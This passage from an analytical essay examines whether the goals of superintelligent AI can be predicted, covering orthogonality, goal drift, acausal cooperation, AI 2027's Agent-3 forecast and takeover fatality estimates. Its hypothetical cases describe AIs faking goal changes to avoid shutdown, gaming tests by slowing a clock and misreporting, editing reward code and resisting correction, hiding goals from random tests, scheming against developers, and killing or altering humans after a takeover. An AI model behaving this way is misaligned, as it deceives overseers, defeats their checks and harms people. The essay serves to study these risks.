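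The philosopher Peter Railton offers a more relevant reason, suggesting that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically important features of a situation may depend on each other, so that removing one ability would damage the other. Dung replies that recognising what is ethically important is different from caring about it. This distinction is enough to defend the mere possibility of an intelligent agent with bad goals, but *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises people who defend this possibility and then reason as if hostile AI were likely. If systems that learn about morality from people usually come to care about it too, Railton's point would make the steward more probable, though the pi-calculator would still be possible.

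Dung's evidence against convergence comes from reinforcement learning, where developers can train a system to do well on almost any reward function, including a meaningless one. He leaves open whether a system could acquire the very broad abilities of a superintelligence from just any reward. These training results are also weaker evidence about final goals if a system doesn't pursue its reward, as in goal misgeneralisation.

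### Armstrong's constructions

Armstrong defends orthogonality by describing how someone could build a capable agent with an arbitrary goal. One design connects a human-level AI whose goal is to calculate decimals of pi to an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. The AI queries the oracle about how many decimals each plan would produce, then carries out the plan that would produce the most. Together they form a superintelligence with the same goal.

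Another construction combines two parts in one AI. The first is intelligent and wants above all not to be erased. The second, which needs very little intelligence, counts decimals and erases the first if there are too few. Armstrong compares this to holding a gun to someone's head, which changes what she works towards without making her less intelligent.

An internalist could object that an oracle that understood morality would refuse to help. But the AI asks the oracle only about decimals, and any superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its own actions. The objection therefore implies that nobody can build a machine that makes such predictions without also caring what people do with them, which seems implausible. Armstrong cites an online commenter's similar point that a chess computer would not start feeding the hungry, however good it became at chess.

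If all superintelligences converged on a few goals, designers who wanted other goals would also fail every time, even if they knew about the convergence and tried to prevent it. Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved that people could build a superintelligence with any goal. One of his proposals, in which a committee of human-level AIs supervises a superintelligence, fails if the superintelligence can trick any such committee.

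### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) attack an argument that superintelligence threatens humanity's existence. Its premises are that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal (orthogonality). They say the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. A system that escapes human control needs general intelligence, like a person's but greater, while orthogonality is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.

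Using one sense throughout doesn't seem to them to help. People with general intelligence can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a superintelligence should be able to do so too. A system with purely instrumental intelligence might play perfect chess without considering anything outside the chessboard, in which case it is no threat. (Müller and Cannon accept that such systems could still do great damage if people designed or used them badly.)

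Müller and Cannon give the example of a much-improved Go program. People who fear AI suppose that the program could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to them to suppose that the program could have the first two thoughts but not the third.

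They list four ways to explain why a superintelligence might keep a bad goal, and Häggström replies to each:

- It can't reflect on its goals. Häggström rejects this because a superintelligence can do whatever thinking people can do.
- It can reflect but doesn't. He thinks it would sometimes reflect, but that how often is an open question and may depend on its design.
- It reflects but doesn't revise its goals. He accepts this in most cases.
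- It revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones. He rejects this because an AI's goals just are what it acts to achieve.

The third explanation is Omohundro's point about goal preservation, which Häggström applies to an AI reflecting on its own goals. He notes that a paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips. He gives a similar answer about the Go program, which can understand the claim that killing all humans has negative utility. If "utility" means games won, the claim is false. If it means the world's pleasure, the program can accept the claim and carry on, since its only goal is to win at Go.

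The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the AI couldn't look beyond its narrow goal and see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that its goal would then never have been to make paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". He later admitted that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal like paperclips, and the Tall Order would deny that.

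Müller and Cannon's own examples support Häggström. They contrast a foot soldier with a general, who may see that it is better to lose a battle in order to win the war. But the general still judges the loss by whether it helps win the war. They also describe an adult who lets a child win at chess, but this adult already cares about the child. Neither example shows someone gaining a concern through reflection that had no basis in what they wanted before. Still, people revise their deepest aims, and a superintelligence's goals might resemble a person's mixture of concerns more than a Go program's single aim.

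### Reflection on unsettled goals

An agent with a precise goal can usually use that goal to decide against changing it. If its goals are vague or conflicting, they may not settle whether to accept a change. Häggström suggests that people try out different aims in life partly because they have no clear view of what they ultimately want. An AI could also discover that its goal makes no sense. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) mentions an AI that wants as many souls as possible to reach heaven and then learns that heaven doesn't exist.

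How an agent settles such questions may depend on the order in which it meets them. Suppose an agent wants people to live well, has never decided whether a computer simulation of a person is a person, and tries to keep each new decision consistent with earlier ones. If it first considers a patient whose brain cells doctors replace one by one with electronic parts, it might decide that the patient survives and conclude that simulations are people. It might then rank a planet covered in happy simulations very highly. If it first considers a chatbot that imitates human complaints without feeling anything, it might decide that software is never a person and later conclude that the patient died during the operation. It would then judge the same planet as if no people lived there.

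Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures an agent's changing goals as a path through the space of possible goals and asks where such paths can end. They can end almost anywhere if orthogonality holds, but all end at the true morality if the Tall Order holds. There might also be a moderate number of end points, each reached by paths from a whole region of the space, or some paths might never settle.

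The intermediate case would make prediction easier in one respect, since a forecaster would need to know only which region an AI's goals started in. Small errors about the starting goals wouldn't matter unless those goals were close to a boundary. But nobody has mapped these regions, and the steward example shows that two paths from the same goals might diverge.

### Changing goals to gain trust

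An agent may sometimes have reason to change even a precise goal. Miller and colleagues think most such cases meet three conditions: the agent expects the change to produce better results by its current utility function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe the change.

Suppose people will switch off the pi-calculator unless it really comes to care about them. Switching it off results in Quiet, which it values at 0. It could rewrite its utility function to give equal weight to decimals and to people living well, with the second scored 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Shared would then score 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5005, and Computers would score 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The new agent narrowly prefers Shared, so people can safely leave it on. By its old utility function, the change improves the outcome from 0 to 0.001.

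The pi-calculator would do even better if it could fake the change and bring about Computers later. As in the gambles described earlier, faking is the better choice if its chance of success is above one in a thousand. So the prediction that the pi-calculator will really change holds only if people are extremely good at checking its goals.

In game theory, an AI also doesn't always benefit from becoming more honest. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the AI can't lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so attackers can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. They then destroy the castle whenever it is weak, which is half the time. If everyone knows that the AI can lie, attackers stay uncertain and only raid the surrounding fields. Suppose the AI loses 10 if the castle is destroyed and 2 if the fields are raided.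 It then loses 5 on average if it can't lie, but only 2 if it can. If it would lose 6 from a raid instead, it does better being honest.

A series of voluntary goal changes can also end badly by the agent's original standard. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance and both adopt the goal of making equal use of paperclips and thumbtacks. A powerful third AI then threatens war unless they come to love thumbtacks and hate paperclips. Both agree, because by their shared goal the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The paperclip maximiser now has the opposite of its original goal. It could have prevented this by adding a condition that ruled out later changes its original goal would reject, but its allies might then have trusted it less.

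Miller and colleagues predict the most convergence where many AIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, slightly weaker competitors die, and nobody can agree to limit the competition. Each AI would gain by giving more weight to whatever makes others treat it well, until little of its original goal remained. Surviving AIs might end up with nearly the same utility function. Even then, aggressive and passive agents could coexist in a stable mixture. An AI far more powerful than any other agent has no such reason to change, so the argument doesn't constrain its ranking of world states.

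### Norms set by a cosmic host

Agents with different rankings can also cooperate without changing what they ultimately want. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that partial moral agreement combined with trade is a more likely route to a very good world than everyone adopting the right morality. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) considers agreements on a far larger scale.

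The cosmic host is the being or group of beings, if any, whose preferences and agreements dominate existence as a whole. It might include alien civilisations, other superintelligences, gods, or the operators of a simulation that we live in. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite or large enough to contain many advanced civilisations. Its members might share norms because similar pressures shaped them, or because each predicts the others' choices and adjusts its own. He also raises the possibility that almost all misaligned AIs would be misaligned in the same direction.

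Bostrom mainly discusses what people should build, but he also expects superintelligences to understand the reasons for obeying such norms better than humans do. He expects them to comply if the reasons are prudential. If the reasons are moral, compliance may depend on the superintelligence already caring about morality as well as understanding the reasons.

Prudence may not be enough to make an AI settle for Shared. The pi-calculator would do so only if the chance that a host would stop it and leave it with nothing were above 99.9 per cent. A more easily satisfied agent that valued Shared at 0.99 would settle for it if that chance were above 1 per cent. Bostrom notes that human values seem easy to satisfy in this way, since most people would prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1 per cent chance of a hundred.

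A forecaster would also have to know what the norms are. Bostrom guesses that they favour modest and cooperative newcomers, but he lists several ways the host might weigh its members' interests, including by number of civilisations, energy and computing operations. A norm that weighted interests by energy might not protect a small population on one planet.

### Cooperation without contact

Members of a cosmic host might be too far apart ever to interact. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that they could still cooperate if they reason in similar ways.

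Suppose two copies of a program are in separate rooms, and each can give up 1 unit so that the other receives 3. Since they run the same code on the same problem, they will make the same choice. Each gains 2 if both give and nothing if both keep their unit, so each copy can reason that giving leads to the better result. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, called this reasoning superrationality. It can also work for agents that are only similar. If one agent's decision to give raises the probability of the other giving by d, its expected gain from giving is 3d − 1, which is positive when d is greater than 1/3.

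Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning because neither choice affects the other. Whatever the other program does, a program that keeps its unit ends up with 1 more than if it had given the unit up. Oesterheld's argument applies only to a superintelligence that treats its choice as evidence about what similar agents choose, believes that the universe contains many such agents, and cares about what happens where they live.

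In *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation*, Oesterheld explains that an agent X may help another agent Y even if Y can never help X, because this makes it more likely that other agents in similar positions will help X. A superintelligence might already know how the others behave, in which case it would learn nothing new from its own choice. In *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, Oesterheld replies that it should commit to cooperating before it learns how they behave.

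A superintelligence that accepted all this would act on a compromise between its own values and those of the other cooperators. The pi-calculator might use some of Earth's resources for things that distant agents value, expecting that some of them would calculate pi in return. It would gain nothing if it cared only about decimals it calculated itself. To predict the compromise, people would need to know what the distant agents want. Oesterheld thinks there is some evidence about this, since a superintelligence's values probably depend on what its creators wanted and what they had the technology to build. But he says AI safety is too young a field to show how far AIs' values would differ from their creators'. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published his work, says in its *Overview* that the subject is not one of its current research priorities.

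If enough distant cooperators cared about creatures like humans, the pi-calculator might choose Shared over Computers on Earth to get more digits of pi calculated elsewhere. Someone who saw only its choices on Earth could easily mistake it for a steward.

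## Whether a slight concern for humans would save them

Once the pi-calculator's machines can work in space, it could leave people the Earth and calculate pi everywhere else. People might welcome this fifth outcome, called Reserve here. An agent that cares only about decimals ranks Reserve just below a larger version of Computers, in which its machines use the Earth as well. The difference is so small that a slight concern for people might reverse the order.

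Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a slight concern for humans to save them. They claim in their book that a superintelligence would prefer a world without people, because people take up things it could use. *Its Favorite Things*, a page on the book's website, supports this with two central points, that "humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem" and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little. Christiano disputes the second point. He assumes for the sake of argument that an AI has already taken over and that its main goals aren't about humans. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about where human survival comes in the AI's ranking.

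### The price of sunlight

An AI that wanted as much energy as possible could surround the Sun with solar collectors. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that the Earth would then freeze, even if the machines never touched it. The AI could keep people alive by leaving a gap in the collectors that lets sunlight reach the Earth.

Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius r of about 6,370 kilometres, at a distance d of about 150 million kilometres. By the time sunlight has travelled that far, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The disc covers πr² of it, so the Earth's share is

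πr² ÷ 4πd² = (r ÷ 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

Let s be that share, and suppose the AI's utility is (1 − w) times the share of the sunlight that it uses for pi, plus w if people survive. Taking all the light gives it 1 − w. Leaving the gap gives it (1 − w)(1 − s) + w, which is higher whenever w is greater than s(1 − w). For numbers this small, that means w > s. A weight on human survival of one part in a billion would therefore be enough for the AI to leave the gap.

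If w is zero, it makes no difference how little the AI would give up by sparing humans. Yudkowsky compares asking the AI for sunlight to asking a man with $170 billion for $77. The man could easily give it, but he won't unless he has some reason to. Yudkowsky uses this comparison to answer people who think an indifferent AI would leave the Earth alone merely because the Solar System is so large.

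### Delay, rivals and the Earth's own matter

Sparing people could cost the AI more than a little light. The last three rows of this table use invented figures.

| What the AI gives up | Share of its main goal lost |
|---|---|
| The Earth's sunlight, if it can use the light of one star | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The Earth's matter, if it would otherwise turn the Sun and planets into computers | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
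| The whole Sun, if it can reach 100 billion stars | 10⁻¹¹ |
| A month, if results are worth 1 per cent less to it for each year of delay | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| A one-in-a-million chance of losing everything to a rival | 10⁻⁶ |
| A twentieth of what it would have won in a race against other AIs | 5 × 10⁻² |

In each case, w has to exceed roughly the share in the second column.

The AI might want the Sun itself as well as its light. *On eating the sun* explains that the energy locked up in matter limits how much a computer can calculate, and the Sun has most of the matter within four light years. An AI confined to the Solar System would have to give up nearly everything to leave the Sun alone, so it would need a weight of about one half. (It could do much better by dismantling the Sun and lighting the Earth with lamps.)

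Soares adds that living things contain energy too. An indifferent AI will use the biosphere as well as the Sun if harvesting the biosphere yields more energy than it takes. He recalls from an old calculation that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. Christiano calls that energy a rounding error.

Christiano thinks delay matters more. An AI that built as fast as possible would make the Earth unlivable for people, and he guesses that avoiding this would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. He puts the total gain from killing people at between one part in a billion and one in a trillion of the AI's eventual resources. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, makes similar guesses in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). But a month's delay would matter much more to an impatient AI,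 as the fourth row shows. Greenblatt notes that impatience would also make an AI less interested in a slow takeover and more willing to accept a deal from people.

Soares also thinks an AI would have reason to kill people because they might build another superintelligence, and getting rid of them would be easier than watching them all. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. He is more worried about competition between AIs. If several are fighting, one that moves a few days faster may take a far larger share of resources, even though waiting would hardly have reduced the total. He thinks this is the most likely way for humanity to die after a takeover.

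All these thresholds express the AI's concern as a fixed share of everything it could want, which may be the wrong way to describe it. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses 1 unit of utility for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. Killing eight billion people is as bad for this AI as losing eight million stars, so it would give up a whole solar system to avoid killing them. But if it can reach a billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, a delay that puts a trillionth of those stars out of reach loses it 100 million stars, and it would let people die to avoid the delay. If extra stars became less valuable to it as it acquired more, it might spare them.

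### Christiano's case for slight kindness

A trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year. Christiano points out that people would spend far more than that on things like preserving the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and sees many ways for it to end up caring a little about the civilisation that created it. An AI might also spare people as part of a bargain with distant agents. He could accept a probability as low as 50 per cent that an AI would care a bit, but not 10 per cent.

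The messiness helps his case because it gives concern for people many chances to appear. Suppose an AI has 1,000 separate wants of equal weight, each with one chance in 1,000 of being a concern for people who already exist. The chance that at least one is such a concern is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. That want's weight of one in 1,000 would be about two million times what sparing the sunlight would require. However, wants from the same training process are unlikely to be independent, so the real chance would probably be lower.

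Humans are the only example so far of highly intelligent minds, and they care slightly about weaker creatures. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to peculiarities of human ancestry. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the book's website, they guess that people's readiness to care about almost any idea they come across may come from peer pressure and tribal life. Christiano answers that AI training has its own peculiarities, which could have the same effect, since developers train models to imitate people, who are often kind, and reward the models for seeming kind.

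Neither side can conclude much from a single species. But Christiano's argument requires much less than what people usually mean by an aligned AI. Almost nothing in training would select against a concern that uses a billionth of an agent's resources, so it is hard to justify great confidence that an AI would give humans no weight at all.

### Wolves, wishes and nematodes

Even if an AI did have such a concern, Soares doubts that it would be for people as they are. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview, he gives the example of wolves. Humans found wolves useful and cared about them a bit, but they cared more about something that wasn't quite a wolf, so they bred dogs. An AI with a slight liking for humans might similarly alter them to better suit its other preferences.

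A slight concern for humans can give an AI a reason to alter people as well as a reason to spare them. Suppose an AI gives a weight of one in a million to the existence of beings like humans. People as they are satisfy this concern to a degree of 0.6, and an altered version would satisfy it completely. The alteration is then worth 0.4 × 10⁻⁶ to the AI, nearly 900 times as much as the Earth's sunlight. The AI may therefore be willing to use a billionth of its resources to change people, even if it wouldn't kill them to gain that much.

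An AI with a slight concern for humans will still try to satisfy it with as few resources as possible. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, while keeping people only as computer simulations of their brains might take a trillionth. The AI could also keep people in a shelter while it boiled the oceans. If it regards simulated people as just as good as living ones, it will choose the simulations however much it cares about people, because both options satisfy its concern equally and the simulations take fewer resources.

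Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want", and list ways this could go wrong. It might grant every wish until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. It might impose the values of the 2020s forever, or count nearly all animals equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. If it put everyone into a simulation and left them alone, the first person to master the controls could become a permanent dictator. They use these examples to illustrate how many kinds of caring there are, and doubt that events would get even this far.

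Christiano doesn't think these examples describe kindness convincingly. Someone who wants to help a creature normally tries something else if the creature hates the proposed help. People who tried to help a weaker species would ask what it wanted and learn that it didn't want to die. Soares responds that a person might agree to each of a series of changes and still end up as something she would have rejected at the start. That could happen, but it is very different from killing everyone. In the same exchange, Soares said that Christiano's argument had made him think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people and warp them.

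Whether a slight concern for humans would save them depends on what the concern is about, which the word "slight" doesn't specify. An AI that wants humanlike things to exist has a reason to improve on people, whereas one that wants existing people to get what they want has a reason to stop when they object.

### Why trade is poor protection

People might instead hope to be useful to an AI. The economist David Ricardo showed that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Suppose one of the AI's machines can do 1,000 repairs or make 100,000 meals in a day, while a person can do one repair or make ten meals. In the time it takes to do one repair, the machine could make 100 meals, but the person could make only ten. If the machine gives the person 50 meals in exchange for a repair, both are better off.

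The machine gains 50 meals a day by trading. But suppose the land and energy that keep the person alive could run a tenth of another machine, enough to make 10,000 meals a day. If the AI can take that land and energy, it gains 200 times as much as it does by trading.

Ricardo's model doesn't include this option. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* notes that the trading partners in it own themselves, and that either can refuse a bad offer and live on what it produces by itself. A conqueror who owned one of them would still allocate its labour efficiently, but its alternative to working for him might be death. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that an AI will trade with people who already have some protection, and that trade doesn't make people without protection any safer. Even protected people might gain very little because, as Econlib's *AI and comparative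 advantage* points out, the theory doesn't determine how the parties divide the gains.

People also resist when things are taken from them by force. While AI systems are only modestly stronger than humans, they could easily lose more by fighting than they would gain, so trade may be the better choice for them. This protection depends on people's ability to fight back, which would be much less of a threat to a superintelligence.

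### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt tries to quantify these considerations in what he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. Assuming that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power, he expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of human extinction at around 25 per cent. His deaths include people whom an AI alters against their will in ways about as bad as dying.

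Greenblatt's extinction figure consists mainly of 15 per cent for industrial expansion that makes the Earth uninhabitable, 4 per cent for AIs that actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to them, and 5 per cent for the takeover itself. The takeover could kill many people even if the AI didn't want to get rid of them afterwards. A weaker AI might release a pandemic because it couldn't win otherwise, and being willing to devote a billionth of its resources to humans would hardly restrain it. If humanity survives, Greenblatt still expects about 35 per cent of people to die. That adds roughly 25 percentage points to the expected share of people who die, on top of the 25 per cent from extinction.

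Greenblatt's figure for industrial expansion depends heavily on slight concern. He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because others would reward them. He gives a 15 per cent chance that this motive would still fail to protect people, for example because of impatience or a race. That leaves people with about a 72 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.85) of being safe from the expansion. He raises this to 75 per cent because some AIs might not want to expand quickly.

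The commenter who imagined the AI with 1,000 units per star accepts the structure of this argument but puts the chance of even a small motive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Replacing 85 per cent with 15 in the same multiplication lowers people's chance of being safe to about 13 per cent. The commenter thinks an AI trained to care about people in the right way probably wouldn't have taken over. This is a fair objection to treating the motive as independent of the takeover, though an AI could care enough about people to spare them but not enough to leave them in charge.

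### Almost the same ranking

Suppose one pi-calculator puts a weight of 10⁻⁹ on human survival and another puts a weight of 10⁻¹⁰ on it. Both would take power from people to get nearly all the matter and energy they can. If sparing people only required giving up the Earth's sunlight, the first would leave it alone and the second would take it. A forecaster could therefore predict almost everything in their rankings correctly and still not know whether anyone would survive.

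None of the methods discussed so far can estimate w with anything near this precision. Orthogonality allows any value of w, and instrumental convergence explains why the AI wants the sunlight but not what it would give up for people. The analogy with evolution suggests that the AI's main goals may be strange, but it could still have a billionth part of kindness alongside them.

Watching the AI's choices would be little better. If a concern of one part in a billion moved the chance of a kind answer away from 50 per cent by the same amount, a tester would need about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ independent trials before the effect was as large as the standard error. She could do better with two options that served the AI's main goal equally well, since the slightest concern would then decide between them. But she would have to know that goal well enough to match the options to within a billionth, and an AI that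 wanted to seem kind would choose the kind option even if it had no concern for humans.

Testing is more realistic for larger weights. Greenblatt gives a 30 per cent chance to a motive of more than one part in 1,000, and by the same calculation, detecting a weight of that size would take only 250,000 trials. If the AI wasn't hiding its preferences, a tester could detect such a concern, and it would outweigh every loss in the table except that of a twentieth in a race.

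## The AI 2027 goals forecast

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) is an attempt to predict the goals of an imaginary AI system, Agent-3, from its training. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it for AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which an AI company automates its own research and soon builds a superintelligence. He describes how the company trains Agent-3, lists six hypotheses about the goals it ends up with, and argues for and against each. He then gives his own probabilities alongside those of two co-authors.

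### Agent-3 and its training

Agent-3 is a fully automated research engineer. It does the work of human engineers, including projects that take weeks, ten times faster and more cheaply. Inside the company, 200,000 copies of it do AI research. It understands human concepts and intentions at least as well as people do, and it knows a lot about its own situation.

In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-3 begins as a language model that predicts internet text. The company developing it then uses reinforcement learning on video games, maths and coding problems, computer tasks, and records of earlier versions doing AI research. Software checks some of the results, and other AIs judge the rest. A document called the Spec sets out how the AI should behave, but it matters for only a small share of the tasks, mostly chatbot conversations and harmful requests. About 95 per cent of the research effort and experimental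 computing power goes into making Agent-3 better at its tasks. Copies of Agent-3 exchange thoughts as long strings of numbers that people can't read. The company is racing its rivals, and its leaders will be satisfied unless somebody finds conclusive evidence that Agent-3 has the wrong goals.

One reader thought this too pessimistic because a company that sells its AI to the public has commercial reasons to make it follow instructions. That may be right, but such an objection is possible only because the forecast is specific. Anyone who expects a different training process can change that assumption and work out what follows.

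### Six hypotheses about its goals

An invented case shows how the hypotheses differ. Agent-3 has to make a program run faster and can't, but it could slow down the clock that the automatic test uses. The Spec requires it to pass the tests and never state anything false. The developers didn't think to add a rule about clocks, but they would want Agent-3 to leave the clock alone and admit that it failed.

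| What Agent-3 wants | What it does |
|---|---|
| To follow the written Spec | Slows the clock and truthfully reports what the clock showed |
| To do what its developers intended | Leaves the clock alone and admits that it failed |
| To follow an unintended version of either | Slows the clock and says the program is faster, having come to count whatever a test confirms as true |
| To get reinforcement | Slows the clock because that scores highest |
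| A proxy, such as low running times | Slows the clock, and keeps doing so after people say the time no longer matters |
| Something else | Slows the clock because AIs in stories cheat |

Someone who saw Agent-3 slow the clock could rule out only the developers' intended goals.

Agent-3 might adopt the goals in its written Spec, since the company trains it to be helpful, harmless and honest. But graders will sometimes mistake answers that only seem honest for honest ones, and training pushes the AI away from the Spec whenever seeming to follow it scores higher than following it.

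An AI that cared about its developers' intentions would do better where the Spec has gaps. Even legal codes, which are longer than most Specs would be, need judges to interpret them in new situations. Agent-3 could usually tell what its developers meant, but it might not care. The developers might also disagree, and their intentions affect training only indirectly, through the Spec that the graders read.

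Agent-3 might instead keep only part of what its developers wanted. Graders can check whether a task is finished more easily than whether a report is honest, so helpfulness may survive training better than honesty. Kokotajlo imagines that the Spec tells Agent-3 to act in humanity's best interests, and that Agent-3 concludes humanity would be better off if AI developed more slowly. If it stops work to complain, people will probably treat this as a bug and keep training it. Even thinking about the question takes time away from its tasks. Training therefore favours an AI that believes its work is good for humanity, and such an AI may sincerely say that it follows the Spec. Carlsmith's point that AIs grasp human concepts early counts in favour of all three hypotheses.

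According to the reinforcement hypothesis, Agent-3 wants high scores for their own sake. An AI that wants anything else will sometimes give up points to get it, and training will then adjust it to care more about points. There are several objections. Conflicts between the Spec and the score might be rare, and training has a finite number of steps. People learn partly through dopamine and other reward signals, but few care about those signals above everything else. Testers could also offer a high score for something the Spec plainly forbids and see whether the AI takes it.

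"Wanting high scores" could mean two things that imply different rankings. An AI that wants the reward itself would edit the code that calculates its score if it could, and would then have a reason to stop people from changing it back. If it were superintelligent, its top-ranked world would be one where its score was as high as possible and nobody could lower it, whether or not people existed there. An AI that wants to do whatever would have scored well in training has no such reason to edit the code and would keep working normally after training ended.

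The proxy hypothesis covers goals like reaching the corner of the maze where the cheese used to be. Kokotajlo gives the example of an AI that trains on thousands of video games and comes to like seeing scores go up. If somebody later added a score counter to its office messaging software, the counter would distract it from its work, even if it knew the number was unrelated to reinforcement. He puts some instrumental goals in the same category, because knowledge and resources help with so many tasks that an AI might come to want them for their own sake. One objection is that following the Spec is also a good way to score highly, so it is unclear why the AI would adopt a different goal.

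The last hypothesis covers everything left over. Agent-3 might imitate the AIs in science fiction, adopt an ideology after thinking about ethics, or converge on moral truth if there is any. It might also end up with whatever goal is simplest, since nearly any goal could give it a reason to do well in training. Most possible goals belong in this category, but it is hard to explain why Agent-3 would acquire any particular one.

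### Weighted and if-else goals

Agent-3 might have several of these goals at once. In a weighted compromise, it balances them whenever they conflict, as someone might give 10 per cent of her income to charity and keep the rest for her family. In an if-else compromise, it follows one goal in some situations and another in the rest. Kokotajlo compares this to a person who thinks only about his career until he sees a child drowning in a pond, and then makes a large sacrifice to help.

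The AI 2027 goals forecast gives the example of an Agent-3 that ignores the Spec and pursues reinforcement in 95 per cent of situations, but obeys the Spec in the 5 per cent where the Spec is explicit. If testers choose 20 situations at random, there is a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) that none of them will reveal any concern for the Spec. Random tests can miss a dangerous goal in the same way if only rare situations activate it. If the AI pursues that goal only when it could really take power, ordinary tests won't reveal it at all.

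An agent with if-else goals may have no single ranking of world states, because it might prefer one outcome while writing code and another while talking to a user. Kokotajlo notes that such an agent could often serve both goals better by replacing them with a weighted compromise, much as Wentworth and Lorell argue about agents with gaps in their preferences. The compromise can give the agent a single ranking, but in both cases the original goals would not determine the weights.

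### What the three forecasters thought

Kokotajlo and his co-authors Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland each estimated how likely each hypothesis was to "feature prominently" in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour.

| Hypothesis | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written Spec | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
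| Reinforcement | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies and instrumental goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| If-else compromise | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Weighted compromise | 40% | 90% | 80% |

The columns add up to more than 100 per cent because several hypotheses can be true at once. Adding up a forecaster's probabilities for the six kinds of goal gives the number of kinds that forecaster expects to matter. The total is 2.6 for Kokotajlo and 2.5 for each of the others, so all three expect a mixture.

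They disagree most about the reinforcement hypothesis. Kokotajlo gives it odds of 1 to 1, Lifland 1 to 4 and Larsen 1 to 19. To reach Kokotajlo's odds, Larsen would need evidence 19 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The forecast doesn't give separate reasons for each person's numbers. Someone who thinks training will eventually correct any AI that forgoes reward should give high odds, and someone impressed by how few people live for their own reward signals should give low odds. Larsen's other answers suggest that he expects Agent-3 to want things that were merely correlated with reward, which is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

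Larsen gave "other" 90 per cent, while each of his colleagues gave it 50 per cent. His figure is harder to interpret. He may think that fiction or moral reasoning will shape Agent-3's goals, or he may simply expect any list written beforehand to miss something important. The second reason would be sensible, but the figure would then be a prediction about the list. Almost any unexpected influence on Agent-3 would support it, and we could learn very little from it about which world states Agent-3 ranks highly.

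### Learning from companies and people

Kokotajlo identifies three sources of evidence about powerful future agents: formal models such as expected utility, today's weaker AI systems, and today's powerful agents, which are people and their organisations. He recommends using all three and develops the comparison with people and organisations at length.

A company with a humanitarian mission may justify every major decision by that mission. Kokotajlo thinks a simpler rule often describes its behaviour well: it rejects anything that obviously conflicts with the mission, then chooses whatever brings the most profit, power or prestige. The market rewards it for profit over several years, much as training rewards Agent-3 for finishing tasks.

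Kokotajlo thinks training could change an AI much as a job can change employees whose ideals conflict with their incentives, though it might also leave the AI's goals unchanged. Such employees may quietly stop believing in the cause, keep using its language but give the words a more convenient meaning, avoid thinking about whether the company does any good, or persuade themselves that it does.

The comparison with people and companies helps find mechanisms that a formal model leaves out, but it doesn't show how often each would occur. Its evidence on reinforcement is mixed, since few people live for dopamine but many companies are devoted to profit. A company's employees also bring ordinary human motives to work, while Agent-3 gets all its motives from training.

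### How an instrumental goal could become final

Kokotajlo also tells a five-step story about how Agent-3's goals might develop:

1. Predicting text produces a model that understands human concepts and can play almost any character.
2. Training it to follow instructions settles it into one role, probably close to the helpful, harmless and honest assistant its developers wanted.
3. Reinforcement on long tasks distorts that role and adds new goals to it.
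4. The goals change more slowly as training continues, and the AI learns to give graders what they want while keeping the goals it has.
5. Once huge numbers of copies are doing AI research and have surpassed human abilities, they may scheme against the company to achieve those goals.

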